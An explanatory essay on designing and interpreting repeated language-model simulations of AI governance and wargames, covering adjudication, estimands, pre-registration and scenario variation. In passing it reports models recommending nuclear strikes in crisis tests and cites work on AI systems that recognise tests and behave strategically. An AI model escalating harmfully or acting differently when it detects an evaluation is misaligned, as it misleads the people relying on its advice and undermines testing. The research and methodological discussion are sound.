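# Running many simulated AI governance scenarios, and what can be concluded from them

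## What a simulated policy game is and why people run many of them

A simulated policy game is an exercise in which players take the roles of governments, companies or other bodies and act in a constructed situation under set rules. It descends from the military wargame. In the 1820s Prussian officers played Kriegsspiel, using tables and dice to determine what a cannon did to a line of infantry. Epstein (2026) recounts in *Thumb on the scale* that by the 1870s many umpires found the tables too slow and ruled from their own judgement. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe the same split at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the 1950s one RAND division built a mathematical Cold War game, and another built one in which players talked through a crisis.

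Simulated policy games can cover subjects other than war. Planners have used them for disaster response, and researchers now use them for AI policy, with scenarios such as races between companies, treaties between governments, and the weeks after an accident. The best-known AI policy games have human players. They include games from RAND and the AI Futures Project, as well as Intelligence Rising, the game behind *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

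Some policy games are designed to teach their players, while others are designed to answer a question. War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, notes that designers of games that address a question increasingly build them for repeated play, so that policymakers can draw inferences from the results. Repeated play produces a count, for example that an agreement survived in 14 of 20 plays.

### One turn, from briefing to coded outcome

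An invented example is a study of whether inspections keep an AI agreement in force. Three governments have signed a treaty that caps the computing power any company may use to train a single AI system. Each turn represents six months and opens with a briefing. In one turn, the players learn that satellite pictures show a large new data centre in one of the three countries, whose government has not declared it. Each player writes down what to do without seeing the others' decisions. One government demands an explanation, another quietly tells its companies to prepare to exceed the cap, and the third denies everything.

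These orders go to the referee, which is the person, rule or model that decides what the players' actions bring about. The referee might rule that the explanation arrives late and convinces nobody, and that a newspaper obtains the secret instruction. The state of the world now includes a public scandal, and the next briefing starts from there. After six turns, a person or program reads the record and enters yes or no for "agreement in force at the end", a step called outcome coding. If no government has withdrawn but two ignore the cap, the answer will depend on who does the coding unless the researchers wrote a rule for that case beforehand.

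A published game follows the same sequence with almost no room for discretion. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play companies in an AI development race that earlier researchers had tried on people. In every round, each company picks Safe or Unsafe before it learns what its rivals picked. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5. In the two-player version, each company also gets a payoff of 1.0 if both chose Safe and 2.0 if both chose Unsafe. If they differ, the unsafe company gets 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. Unsafe therefore always gives a company the higher payoff within a single round, whatever its rival picks.

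The catch comes at the end. From the fifth round onward the race stops after each round with probability 0.2, which makes nine rounds on average. The company in front takes a prize of 100, but it must first survive a draw that can wipe out everything it has earned. The chance of that setback is

q = p × (number of Unsafe rounds ÷ number of rounds),

where p is 0.10, 0.60 or 0.90 depending on the condition. A winner that chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine, with p at 0.60, loses everything with probability 0.60 × 6/9 = 0.40. A program does this arithmetic and the language models only choose, so the referee has nothing to interpret and the coder only has to count. The price is that a company can do two things and no more. Nobody can propose a treaty in this game, let alone an inspection.

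Most policy games fall between these two, and they differ in how much freedom the referee has. In rigid adjudication the rules decide the result, in free adjudication the referee decides, and in semi-rigid adjudication the referee may overrule the rules. Epstein measured how much this choice matters in an exercise about an AI incident. Each action came with stated odds, which the referee turned into a target number for the roll of a 20-sided die. He kept the die rolls fixed and had a language model rule twice on the same 378 actions. The second ruling changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when the model adjusted a number from the rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the number alone. The work is a preprint based on nine games, and it measures how consistent the rulings are, not whether they are right. Still, it supports a warning that Epstein takes from the wargaming scholar Stephen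 Downes-Martin that the referee is the dominant player rather than a neutral controller, because whoever rules on the moves determines what everyone else sees happen in the game.

### Who plays, and what a run costs

Games with human players are the oldest kind and the slowest. A small group needs twenty minutes or more for a light tabletop exercise. A policy game at a think tank takes one to three days, and CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* notes that the best players are busy and often have to fly in. Planning and playing a game usually takes months in total, according to Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American applied physics laboratory.

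Human play also relies the most on judgement that no one writes down. Players are influenced by their own careers and moods, and are often more willing to act than real officials. According to commentary in War on the Rocks, accounting for such differences would take more experiments than even a well-funded game with human players could run. This is the main reason the number of games stayed low, since a team that can afford only three will not use two of them to repeat the first.

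A rule-based agent is a program that follows written instructions. Four such agents serve as a benchmark in the race game. One always plays Safe, one always plays Unsafe, and the other two copy the opponent's last move after opening with Safe or with Unsafe. A computer can play thousands of games between them in moments. The author puts all the judgement into the rules before play begins, so a critic can read it, but writing the rules is slow for any game more complex than a choice between two moves. RAND built an automated wargame with such agents in the 1980s, the RAND Strategy Assessment System. Hogan and Brennen report that its developers expected to spend most of 1984 on fewer than half a dozen models of how leaders escalate. Rule-based agents also cannot respond to moves their authors did not foresee, so automation was mostly limited to games with fixed menus of moves.

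Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, removed that restriction. The designer describes a role in a paragraph, adds the briefing and asks the model what the player does. A run takes minutes or less. But much of the judgement now comes from the model's training, where it is hard to inspect. That includes how a trade minister behaves under pressure. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated policymaking, notes that such agents can produce plausible interactions without reproducing the actors, actions or outcomes of real policy processes.

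Some games combine these kinds. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-powered adversary in a hypothetical Arctic crisis. The game tested whether an off-the-shelf system could credibly act as a state.

### Runs, scenarios, variations and repeats

A run is one complete play, from the starting situation to the recorded outcome. In the invented inspection study, a run has six turns and ends in a yes or no. The scenario is the starting situation and the scripted events, which here are the three governments, the cap, and the satellite pictures in the first turn. Suppose the researchers play this scenario ten times with no inspectors and ten times with a standing inspectorate, and change nothing else. The inspectorate is a variation, a deliberate change to one element of the game.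 Within each set of ten, every run after the first is a repeat, which differs from the first only by chance, through dice or the randomness in a language model's output. If the researchers then write a second scenario, in which the trouble starts with a stolen AI system, and play it the same way, they have 2 scenarios × 2 versions × 10 plays = 40 runs.

Epstein's exercise has this structure on a small scale. Seven roles play out the aftermath of an AI incident over six one-month turns. The variations are three standards for what counts as proof of the AI agents' intentions: their reasoning records, their behaviour alone, or reasoning records supported by a second source. He played each variation three times, with different dice rolls for each repeat, for a total of nine runs.

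Those nine runs contain the 378 actions mentioned above, and a careless author could report the larger number as the sample size. Pham and colleagues avoid this by using the race as their unit of analysis, because each decision depends on what happened earlier in the same race. Runs that share a scenario are also dependent, though less strongly, and statisticians account for this with the intraclass correlation and the effective sample size.

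### Snow Globe

Hogan and Brennen built Snow Globe at IQT Labs, part of a technology investor that serves the American intelligence agencies, and released the code in 2024. It was an early system for automating games in which players may answer in free text. It has three kinds of agent. Control moderates and referees the game. Players respond to events, and each can be given a persona, a written description of the player's outlook. A team collects its members' answers and has a leader merge them into one. The program keeps a running history of the game and prompts each player with that history and the question "What action or actions do you take in response?" Control then receives all the plans and an instruction to combine them into an account of the next month. The designers added "Include unexpected consequences" to that instruction so that the account would include events no leader orders,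 such as strikes, riots and accidents.

The first demonstration was HAIWIRE, a tabletop exercise about AI incidents. Participants draw a random incident, followed by a series of further developments, and say how they would respond to each. In the published example, a company's chess robot has broken the finger of a seven-year-old opponent, and then the company's staff are furious that they learned about it online. One language model played the whole group, and its answers (apologise, investigate, recall the product, hold open forums) read like a competent corporate memo. A game took under a minute on a consumer graphics card. At one minute each, 300 games would take five hours, while a group of people spending twenty minutes on each game would need 100 hours. But each new development is drawn at random regardless of the player's answers, so the exercise barely needs a referee, and it produces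 text with no outcome to count.

The second demonstration did count outcomes. Two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, dispute a province, and each leader has either a "dove" or a "hawk" persona. Hogan and Brennen ran three of the four possible pairings 20 times each, with a single move covering a year. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two doves, 4 runs when only Crimsonia's leader was a hawk, and 14 runs with two hawks. They took this as evidence that repeated runs can show causal relationships between personalities and outcomes, but cautioned against putting much trust in the raw frequencies.

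The hawk in Crimsonia had instructions to unify its people "even if it requires starting a war", so the result shows mainly that the model follows instructions. The choice of model also matters. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards negotiation even when that contradicted its persona, and that a larger model did so less.

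### What later systems do differently

Snow Globe's developers returned to human players for a game in April 2025. They gave the six players AI assistants that ran on a larger model, to study how intelligence officers work with such tools. They also connected the system to a dataset of 496 historical crises so that users don't have to invent every scenario.

Other groups limited what the referee can do. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a simulation of government institutions, the referee may only react. It routes messages and resolves outcomes but introduces no corrupt events of its own. A separate language model scores the transcripts for failures of integrity, so no model grades its own conduct. Snow Globe's control agent, by contrast, can both invent developments and answer questions about the finished game. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) simulates 12,278 people at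 a university ceremony during an emergency, using a language model to decide where each person wants to go and a conventional program to move the crowd. Planners can intervene halfway through and compare the branches. This is useful for exploration, but a branch opened because the previous one looked interesting does not count as a repeated run.

*GPS-Bench* differs most from the early design. It reconstructs its actors from documents, whereas most systems prompt a model to play a stock character, and it scores the simulated actions and their effects against what actually happened.

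The number of runs has grown too. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) covers 320 games with four models, and *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 1,100 rounds of a party game about hidden impostors, with 100 rounds for each configuration. The games have also become more open. In *Shall We Play a Game?* (2025), Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames and sorted them by how much creativity the players and the referee have. They found a sharp recent shift towards open-ended games, especially on the players' side.

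### The hope, and an early doubt

Playing a game once produces one story, and a minister may remember a vivid story for years even if it was not typical. Hogan and Brennen argue that no simulation of a complicated situation should produce a single correct answer, because so much depends on details that nobody supplied, and that repeated runs show the range of possible outcomes. If an ending has a one-in-twenty chance of occurring in each run, a single game will probably miss it, but a hundred independent runs will include it at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent.

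Many runs also let researchers compare conditions. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, adding more rival powers made war more frequent with all four models, by 5 to 30 percentage points depending on the model. A single game per model could not have distinguished this effect from chance. But the 320 games don't show whether governments would behave the same way. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such simulations as a source of hypotheses and a pre-test, not a substitute for field experiments.

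In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three leading language models play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis and found that none ever chose to accommodate or withdraw. Commentators in War on the Rocks replied that wargames played by language models provide data about the models, not about the human behaviour that drives conflict.

Another doubt, about whether anyone can design useful scenarios, is older than all of these systems. *Wargaming AGI development* (Blough, 2022), posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2022, proposed adapting military wargames to the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. National budgets would become research funding, and armies would become pools of researchers. A commenter objected that military games have a much firmer basis. Running many scenarios under different assumptions might help, the commenter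 allowed, but it seemed incredibly hard to design them so that anything useful came out. The respondent agreed that an AI game would have no predictive power at that stage, but argued that it would produce concrete situations against which people could check their ideas and let them watch several factors interact at once. Language models have since made the runs cheap, but this doesn't resolve the commenter's doubt about designing the scenarios.

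## Deciding what the runs are meant to show

Researchers should write down their claim before the first run, because it determines which scenarios, players and comparisons they need. Runs are easy to produce in large numbers, so researchers who wait until afterwards will have plenty of patterns to choose from, and some of those will be due to chance.

The worked numbers from here on come from an invented study, a larger version of the treaty game sketched above. Language models play two states and two AI companies for eight turns under the same cap on computing power. Some runs have a standing inspectorate that can visit data centres, and the others have no inspectors. The researchers want to know how much inspections change the share of runs that end with the agreement still in force.

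Experience with human players gives a reason to ask whether inspectors would help. Three senior facilitators looked back on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that trust was hard to secure and deception was common, even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety. These findings rely on the facilitators' recollections and don't show whether inspectors would have helped.

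### Four things a result can be about

Suppose the agreement survives more often in runs with inspectors. The researchers could take this as a fact about the rules of their simulation, the language model that played, how people would play, or what real governments and companies would do. Each of these conclusions needs more evidence beyond the runs than the one before it.

A claim about the game's rules needs the least evidence. If the rules give inspectors a 0.6 chance of finding a hidden data centre in each turn, a state that hides one for all eight turns escapes detection with probability 0.4⁸, which is less than one in a thousand. This can be calculated without a language model, and it holds in the game even if real inspectors would be far less effective. The researchers have to publish the rules, check that the program follows them, and vary the 0.6 to see how much the result depends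 on it.

A claim about a model must hold when details that ought not to matter are changed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a test of how models handle escalation and arms control, cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. The prompt's language can matter even more than its wording. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed nation on whether to strike a defenceless opponent. In contested scenarios, Claude Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, recommended a launch 93 per cent of the time in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. When the prompt was in English but told the model to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Five other models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, whatever the language. Tests run only in English would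 not have shown that Claude Sonnet's high launch rate depended on the language.

Models may also recite history. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a set of Napoleonic wargames in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened in the game. A model in the inspection study might repeat what it has read about nuclear inspectors, so the researchers need some scenarios that depart from that record. If they want to know what the model would do for a real ministry, they also need to consider that it may treat a treaty differently if it can tell that the treaty is part of a game. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that tests remain informative about behaviour in actual use only if testers allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason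 strategically.

Extra runs don't remove any of these problems. League and Dawson compare a biased model to a butcher's scale with a thumb on it, which gives a very precise wrong answer if you weigh the same steak a hundred times. To detect the thumb, someone has to check the scale against something else.

Supporting a claim about human players requires having people play the same game, because models and people can play very differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* describes a wargame between the United States and China in which models could respond more aggressively than national-security experts. In *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that even a close match would be enough, since a model that mirrored people's decisions in a wargame would still not capture how strange people are.

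Conclusions about real governments and companies are harder still to support, because an expert who plays a minister for two days has no voters or legal department to worry about. The researchers would need records of how such institutions behaved in comparable cases, and people from inside them who can say which constraints the game leaves out. Li, Das and Shirado (2025), in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, show how much work this takes even in a favourable setting. They spent about sixteen months with a university's emergency team on a simulation of a graduation ceremony, which grew to 13,000 agents. They began with scenarios that the team could verify and checked the simulator against real data as they went. The team used the results for volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, and nobody treated them as forecasts. Researchers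 simulating an AI inspection treaty would have no yearly event like a graduation to check against. The nearest records come from nuclear and chemical arms control, and the researchers would have to argue that those records are relevant to AI.

### Exploring assumptions and predicting events

When no such check is possible, a simulation can still help people reason. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) distinguishes two uses of models that people often confuse. In the first, analysts consolidate existing knowledge into a single model and use it to predict how a system will behave. In the second, which Bankes called exploratory modelling, they run computational experiments to see what follows from many different sets of assumptions about a system that remains very uncertain.

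His argument appears at greater length in an earlier RAND report, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (1992). Engineers can test a predictive model by experiment, but most systems that concern policymakers can't be tested this way. No one can therefore show that any single model of them is correct, and no conclusion is safe until the analyst has looked at alternative models. A run of an exploratory model therefore gives information about the model itself. This can still be valuable, because even in a simple model, an innocent-looking assumption can have implications that surprise the model's creators. The analyst must look outside the model to establish whether the surprise has anything to do with the real problem.

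Bankes illustrates the confusion with a fictional story. The American Joint Chiefs commission a combat simulation that includes every factor anyone can think of. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so the staff can run only a few cases. The graphics impress the sponsors, and the managers get promoted. Then critics find unrealistic outputs, and someone notices that a small change in the inputs greatly changes the result. The project collapses, and work begins on its successor. The detail made the simulation look realistic without making it more accurate. It is just as tempting to mistake fluent language model transcripts for accurate ones, and they cost much less to produce.

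In the inspection study, exploration would mean varying the chance that inspectors find a hidden data centre, the gain from cheating and the penalty for getting caught. Suppose that inspections preserve the agreement only when the chance of discovery is above 0.3 per turn. This finding is useful even though it isn't a prediction, because the researchers can then ask engineers whether real inspectors could do that well. They could also test inspections under unfavourable assumptions, with weak inspectors and a strong temptation to cheat. If inspections still help, they should also help in easier cases, provided that nothing in those cases makes them backfire. Bankes recommends this kind of reasoning, along with searches for worst cases, and insists that the main result of a study is its argument rather than any program's output.

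In an exploratory study, the share of sets of assumptions under which a policy helps depends on which sets the researchers chose. If inspections help under 70 of 100 sets, that does not mean they have a 70 per cent chance of helping, because another team could have written fifty more sets in which inspections fail.

The word "exploration" also needs care now that language models are the players. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from a British defence think tank, presents a study of American nuclear strategy in crises set in 2030 and 2035, and its stated goal is exploration, not prediction. Under Bankes's definition, such a study must vary its assumptions to count as exploration. A thousand runs of one scenario with one model explore only one set of assumptions, however much the resulting stories differ.

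### Four types of policy game

The purpose of a game also determines whether a count is useful. Gruetzemacher and colleagues take four types of policy game from a 2020 review by the wargaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels: system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. The four types lead to quite different questions about AI inspections.

| Type of game | A question about AI governance | What many runs add |
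|---|---|---|
| System exploration | Who gets involved when a state suspects an undeclared data centre, and who waits for whom? | Connections that the designers had missed |
| Alternative conditions | Does an agreement survive more often with inspectors than without? | An estimate of the difference |
| Innovation | How could inspectors check a data centre without learning a company's secrets? | More ideas, until the players start repeating themselves |
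| Evaluation | Does a draft inspection clause hold up when a signatory sets out to cheat? | A record of the ways it fails |

The invented study is a game of alternative conditions, so its result is a difference between two shares of runs. Frequencies are much less informative in an innovation game. If players propose tamper-proof cameras in 60 per cent of runs, the researchers have learned only that this model tends to suggest cameras. The best idea may turn up only once, and an engineer would have to judge whether it works.

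### What language-model games are evidence of

Payne's nuclear-crisis games between language models prompted an argument in 2026 over what such games can show. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) define a wargame as a way of studying how humans think under strategic conditions. Players bring professional habits and tolerances for risk that might never surface in an interview. Much of a wargame's value lies in learning how and why they decide, so the discussion after the game is very important. Panda and Reddie therefore call it a "category error" to treat games among language models as wargames. Such games provide data on the models but offer little help in understanding a nuclear crisis between human leaders. They do see plenty of other uses for language models, such as writing scenarios, helping players think through an adversary's likely responses,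 helping the referee judge an unusual move, or searching hundreds of pages of notes for patterns.

League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, agree that games among models are much more informative about models than about how people would fight a war, but they dispute the conclusion that such games fall outside wargaming. They expect AI systems to increasingly inform national-security decisions, and think future decision-makers are more likely to be teams of people and machines than people alone. They would therefore replace "human" with "decision-maker" in Panda and Reddie's definition. They argue that a wargame about the starship's decisions in *Star Trek* would go wrong if it modelled the captain but left out Data, the android officer. They also want AI players judged against human players, who have biases of their own, rather than against perfection.

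In *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue that no wargame that relies on language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to outside checking, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They worry that in an open-ended game the model's text determines both what an actor attempts and what then becomes true in the simulated world. They argue that neither ordinary benchmarks nor the wargames themselves can establish safety in such a setting. In their view, the proper use of these games today is to stress-test AI agents that may influence decisions. Matlin and Riedl also both worked on the review of AI in wargames by Matlin and colleagues.

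Matlin and Riedl name five ways such games can fail, and all five could plausibly occur in the inspection study. Officials who already favour inspections might commission the runs and present their preference as a finding, which would be decision laundering. Adjudication would be opaque if nobody could tell why the referee let the inspectors find one data centre and miss another. Roles would collapse if the two rival states began to sound like the same obliging assistant. Escalation could come through adjudication if the referee added a border clash that no player ordered. Strategic imagination would fail if no state in any run thought of renting computing power in a third country.

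The first two positions are closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Panda and Reddie don't object to the study of "machine psychology", and League and Dawson don't claim that models stand in for people. They differ over the word "wargame" and, more importantly, over who will make decisions. Panda and Reddie write that, as of 2026, the wars that are likely are still best described as human-controlled conflict. If League and Dawson are right about mixed teams, a model's response to suspected cheating becomes part of a government's response. Even then, the runs would cover only the model's part, and researchers would have to study separately how officials use its advice.

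Matlin and Riedl's condition applies to both. It covers games in which people play every role if a language model writes the scenarios or helps to referee, both uses that Panda and Reddie recommend. It would also apply to the games that League and Dawson hope states could use to anticipate the advice an adversary's AI system will give. The disagreement is about how much proof should come before use, and changing a definition won't settle it.

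All three positions allow the inspection study to make a claim about how particular models behave under particular rules, but none of them would justify telling a treaty negotiator that inspections work.

### Writing the target quantity

The question "Do inspections help?" is still too vague to estimate. A study's estimand is the exact number it sets out to estimate, together with the set of cases over which that number is defined. For the invented study, the estimand could be the share of runs with the agreement in force after turn eight when there is a standing inspectorate, minus the share when there is none. This difference would be averaged over a fixed list of scenarios and role descriptions, for one named version of a language model under the published rules.

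Each part of that sentence settles a choice that could otherwise change the answer. The researchers need a coding rule for whether an agreement that survives only on paper counts as "in force". "Without one" could mean that the states know nothing about each other's data centres, or that they still have satellite pictures, and inspections will look more useful in the first case. The researchers must also choose between reporting a difference and a ratio. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent is ten percentage points, but someone writing a press release could call it a doubling.

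The average conceals another choice. Written out, the target quantity is

D = Σ wₛ × (share in force with inspections in scenario s − share in force without them in scenario s),

where the weights wₛ add up to 1. Suppose there are two scenarios. When the trouble starts with a hidden data centre, inspections raise survival from 40 to 70 per cent. When it starts with a stolen AI system, survival is 50 per cent either way. With equal weights, D is 15 percentage points. If the hidden data centre gets a weight of 0.9, D is 27 points, and at 0.1 it is only 3. All three numbers are correct answers to different questions, and no quantity of runs will choose between them. Equal weights are a reasonable default for a list of scenarios, as long as nobody mistakes them for estimates of how often each kind of trouble occurs.

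The definition should include the model's version and the date because companies change their models. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) reports a fairness test of commercial language models that took thirteen months and 248,400 calls. During that time, two models were retired, one disappeared, and one changed but kept the same name. To keep the model fixed, League and Dawson recommend working closely with the vendor or storing a copy locally. However, using a local copy usually rules out the newest systems, which may be the ones that decision-makers use.

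### Registering the analysis in advance

Researchers register an analysis by depositing a dated plan, before the runs begin, where nobody can alter it unnoticed. The plan guards against selective reporting. If inspections have no effect and the researchers test ten independent outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one false alarm. If they report only that outcome, it will look like a solid finding.

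The plan for the inspection study would include the target quantity, the scenarios and prompts, the coding rule, the number of runs, the method of analysis and the rules for discarding runs. A run that stops in turn five because of a software fault has no outcome, and someone who has already seen the results may be tempted to decide case by case whether to discard such runs.

*Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a pre-registered test of cheap AI models on a new strategy game, shows why the discard rule matters. The accounts with both model providers ran out of credit partway through one batch, which also predated a correction to how the program handled forced moves. The researchers discarded and reran the whole batch. They reported only the second attempt's results, but disclosed the first attempt and explained why they had discarded it. They also listed the random seeds, the starting numbers that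 fix a program's sequence of chance events. Readers can therefore see that the rerun followed a technical failure, and have less reason to suspect that it happened because someone disliked the first result.

Registering a plan in advance protects less in a simulation than in a medical trial, because a simulation is much easier to run secretly beforehand. Someone with a language model can play 300 games over a weekend, find the prompt that gives the desired answer, and then register that prompt. Researchers can reduce this risk by logging every run from the start and by setting aside some scenarios that nobody plays until the plan is public.

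Researchers can still explore before they commit to a design. Bankes describes a process in which early models shape the design of later ones, and a plan fixed on the first day would prevent that. The inspection researchers can begin with a pilot in which they freely rewrite briefings and try out rules. Then they freeze the design, register it and count only the runs that follow, because they chose the design after seeing the pilot runs.

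## Writing the scenarios and choosing what to vary

Before the pilot begins, someone has to decide who the actors are, what they want, what they know, what they may do, which outside events they face, how long the game lasts, who rules on the moves and what counts as the outcome. Any of these choices can change how often an agreement survives. The AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation, an open-source game about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), illustrates most of them. Four AI companies compete for computing power, money and influence in yearly turns, under the governments of the United States and China. Each company's own language model plays it, so Claude plays Anthropic and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek.

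### Actors, goals and information

Because Claude always plays Anthropic, the results are hard to interpret. The developers report that Claude consistently improved the most on its starting position, which could be due to Claude or to the position Anthropic starts from. More runs won't separate the two, but rotating the roles can. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, had eight models take turns in all six roles of a game about American pressure on Greenland. With four models and four companies there are 24 possible castings, but four are enough for every model to play every company once.

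A designer can write the characters by hand or, as in *GPS-Bench*, build them from documents. The designer can easily change one trait of a handwritten character and compare the results, but the player may simply carry out the instruction, as Snow Globe's hawk did. Characters built from documents are harder to vary, because changing one trait can contradict the rest of the record.

Players also take goals from the scoring rule. The AGI simulation combines a formula, which rewards resources, with an alignment score from a panel of language models. When the developers gave the formula more weight, players bought computing power and invested. When they gave the alignment score more weight, players sent more honest messages and held back in the race. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* ranks the results instead of scoring them, which keeps the models from doing arithmetic with arbitrary numbers.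 Its players choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends at the first attack. The prompt ranks attacking a passive opponent as best, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack and, worst of all, doing nothing when attacked. However, a study of inspections needs to vary how tempting it is to cheat, and a ranking can't express that.

Scenario writers also decide what each player knows. In the AGI simulation, companies are always truthful about their actions, so inspectors would have nothing to discover. A game about inspections needs a private record of what each player has done, with the program revealing only what inspectors or satellites find.

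Real country names supply a lot of context without extra writing, along with whatever the model has read about those countries. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) uses realistic future conflict zones because earlier studies had used fictional or historical settings. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) also tried the opposite, replacing the names in a crisis over Taiwan with labels such as "player nation" and "counterpart". A model may still recognise the crisis, so anonymous labels only reduce the influence of what it has read.

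### A menu of actions or free text

When players choose from a fixed menu of actions, researchers can count their choices directly and compare them across thousands of runs. The AGI simulation allows up to two actions per turn from a list of seven, including buying computing power, building influence, lobbying a government and weakening a competitor. The list doesn't include international agreements or verifiable safety commitments, though the developers hope to add both. Until they do, the game can't produce a treaty, so its results can't show whether players would choose one.

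Free text lets players propose things the designer never thought of, but someone then has to score the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that earlier crisis games used fixed options because free answers are hard to compare. They collected 20 answers to the same prompt and used a program to score how much each pair differed in meaning, with 0 for identical texts. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37, so they treated scores of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in substance. All five models they tested, which newer ones have since replaced, gave inconsistent advice by this standard. The score doesn't identify which answer would start a war, so a study of treaties would also have to code the answers separately.

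A compromise is to have players write their plan freely and then choose the closest menu entry, or "something else" if none fits. If players choose "something else" often during the pilot, the menu is too short.

### Shocks, length, referee and outcome

The AGI simulation comes with one scenario without shocks and three with them: a partial nationalisation of computing power, a round of tariffs on AI hardware, and a breakthrough in understanding how AI systems work. Scripting shocks for fixed turns gives every run the same events, which makes runs easier to compare, but the script may determine the result. In a few dozen runs of three turns each, the breakthrough encouraged openness and the nationalisation encouraged hoarding, though the developers treat both patterns as preliminary. Random shocks cover more situations but add noise. In either case, the shocks have to be the same with and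 without the policy under study, or the comparison will mix the effects of the policy with those of the shocks.

The length of the game matters most when players know it. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* used games that stopped after ten periods. In two-player games, 65 per cent ended in war when the prompt described the number of periods as unknown, and all 80 did when it gave the number as ten. A player has nothing to lose by attacking in the last period, which removes the reason for restraint in the period before, and so on back to the start. A designer can hide the end or make it random. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, 2020) uses a race model in which another round follows each round with probability ω, so a race lasts 1 ÷ (1 − ω) rounds on average, or ten when ω is 0.9. A random end lets the designer tell players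 the truth about the length, but it produces runs of unequal length, and an agreement has more chances to fail in fifteen turns than in three.

The AGI simulation divides the referee's work among three panels, each made up of Claude, GPT and Gemini. The first reviews each company's reasoning and proposed actions, and can send them back twice before the company forfeits its turn. The second scores the state of the world and each company's conduct after the actions take effect. The third updates the two governments' values once a year. It uses the median of the three opinions and moves no value by more than five points out of 100, which limits the influence of one outlying opinion. Of the four players, only DeepSeek has no model from its own family on the panels. The developers found that earlier jurors made arithmetic mistakes when enforcing resource limits. Newer models fixed this, but an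 ordinary program would be safer.

*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* takes two other useful precautions. The referee checks for consent, so one institution can't simply announce what another has done. The rules that differ between conditions are in the players' memories rather than the referee's instructions, which gives the referee less opportunity to favour one condition.

The last choice is which outcome to measure. The AGI simulation's "Universal Prosperity Score" is a panel's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, and nobody can check whether a score of 62 is right. In the security game, a program records whether war broke out, when, and how many players attacked. The timing showed that nearly all the wars in the basic two-player version began in the first period, since games that ended in war averaged only 0.02 peaceful periods before it. The game was designed to study repeated interaction,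 but this version mostly measured opening moves.

### What should matter, what shouldn't, and chance

Some variations change the substance of a scenario, such as how far ahead the leading company is, how much the states trust each other or how good the inspectors are. Others change only the presentation, for example by paraphrasing the briefing, reordering the menu options or renaming the two invented countries.

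A study needs both kinds of variation as well as repeats, because each guards against a different mistake. Suppose an agreement survives in 60 of 100 runs with inspectors and 45 of 100 without. Repeats show whether chance could explain the gap, but not whether it depends on one phrase in the briefing, since that phrase appears in every repeat. If the figures change to 48 and 47 when the briefing is paraphrased, the researchers have learned that the gap depends on the wording, but very little about the effect of inspections. Shrivastava and colleagues found that for most of the models they tested, paraphrases could change answers more than random sampling did.

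Researchers have to judge which details of a scenario are superficial. Swapping the invented country names Azuristan and Crimsonia should not matter, but replacing them with France and China changes the alliances, armies and history. Even arbitrary labels can matter. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of language models abandoned some equally valid conventions far more readily than others. A paraphrase can also change the scenario, for example by turning a treaty under which states "must" admit inspectors into one under which they "should". Before researchers treat two versions as equivalent, someone who doesn't know the study's purpose should confirm that they mean the same thing.

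### Control runs

Simulating players who choose at random shows what the rules produce without any reasoning by the players. In the Greenland game, four of the eight menu options count as escalation, so a random player escalates half the time. In the security game, two random players both hold back in a given period with probability 0.25, so their chance of staying at peace for ten periods is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Compared with random play, a war rate of 65 per cent is therefore a sign of restraint.

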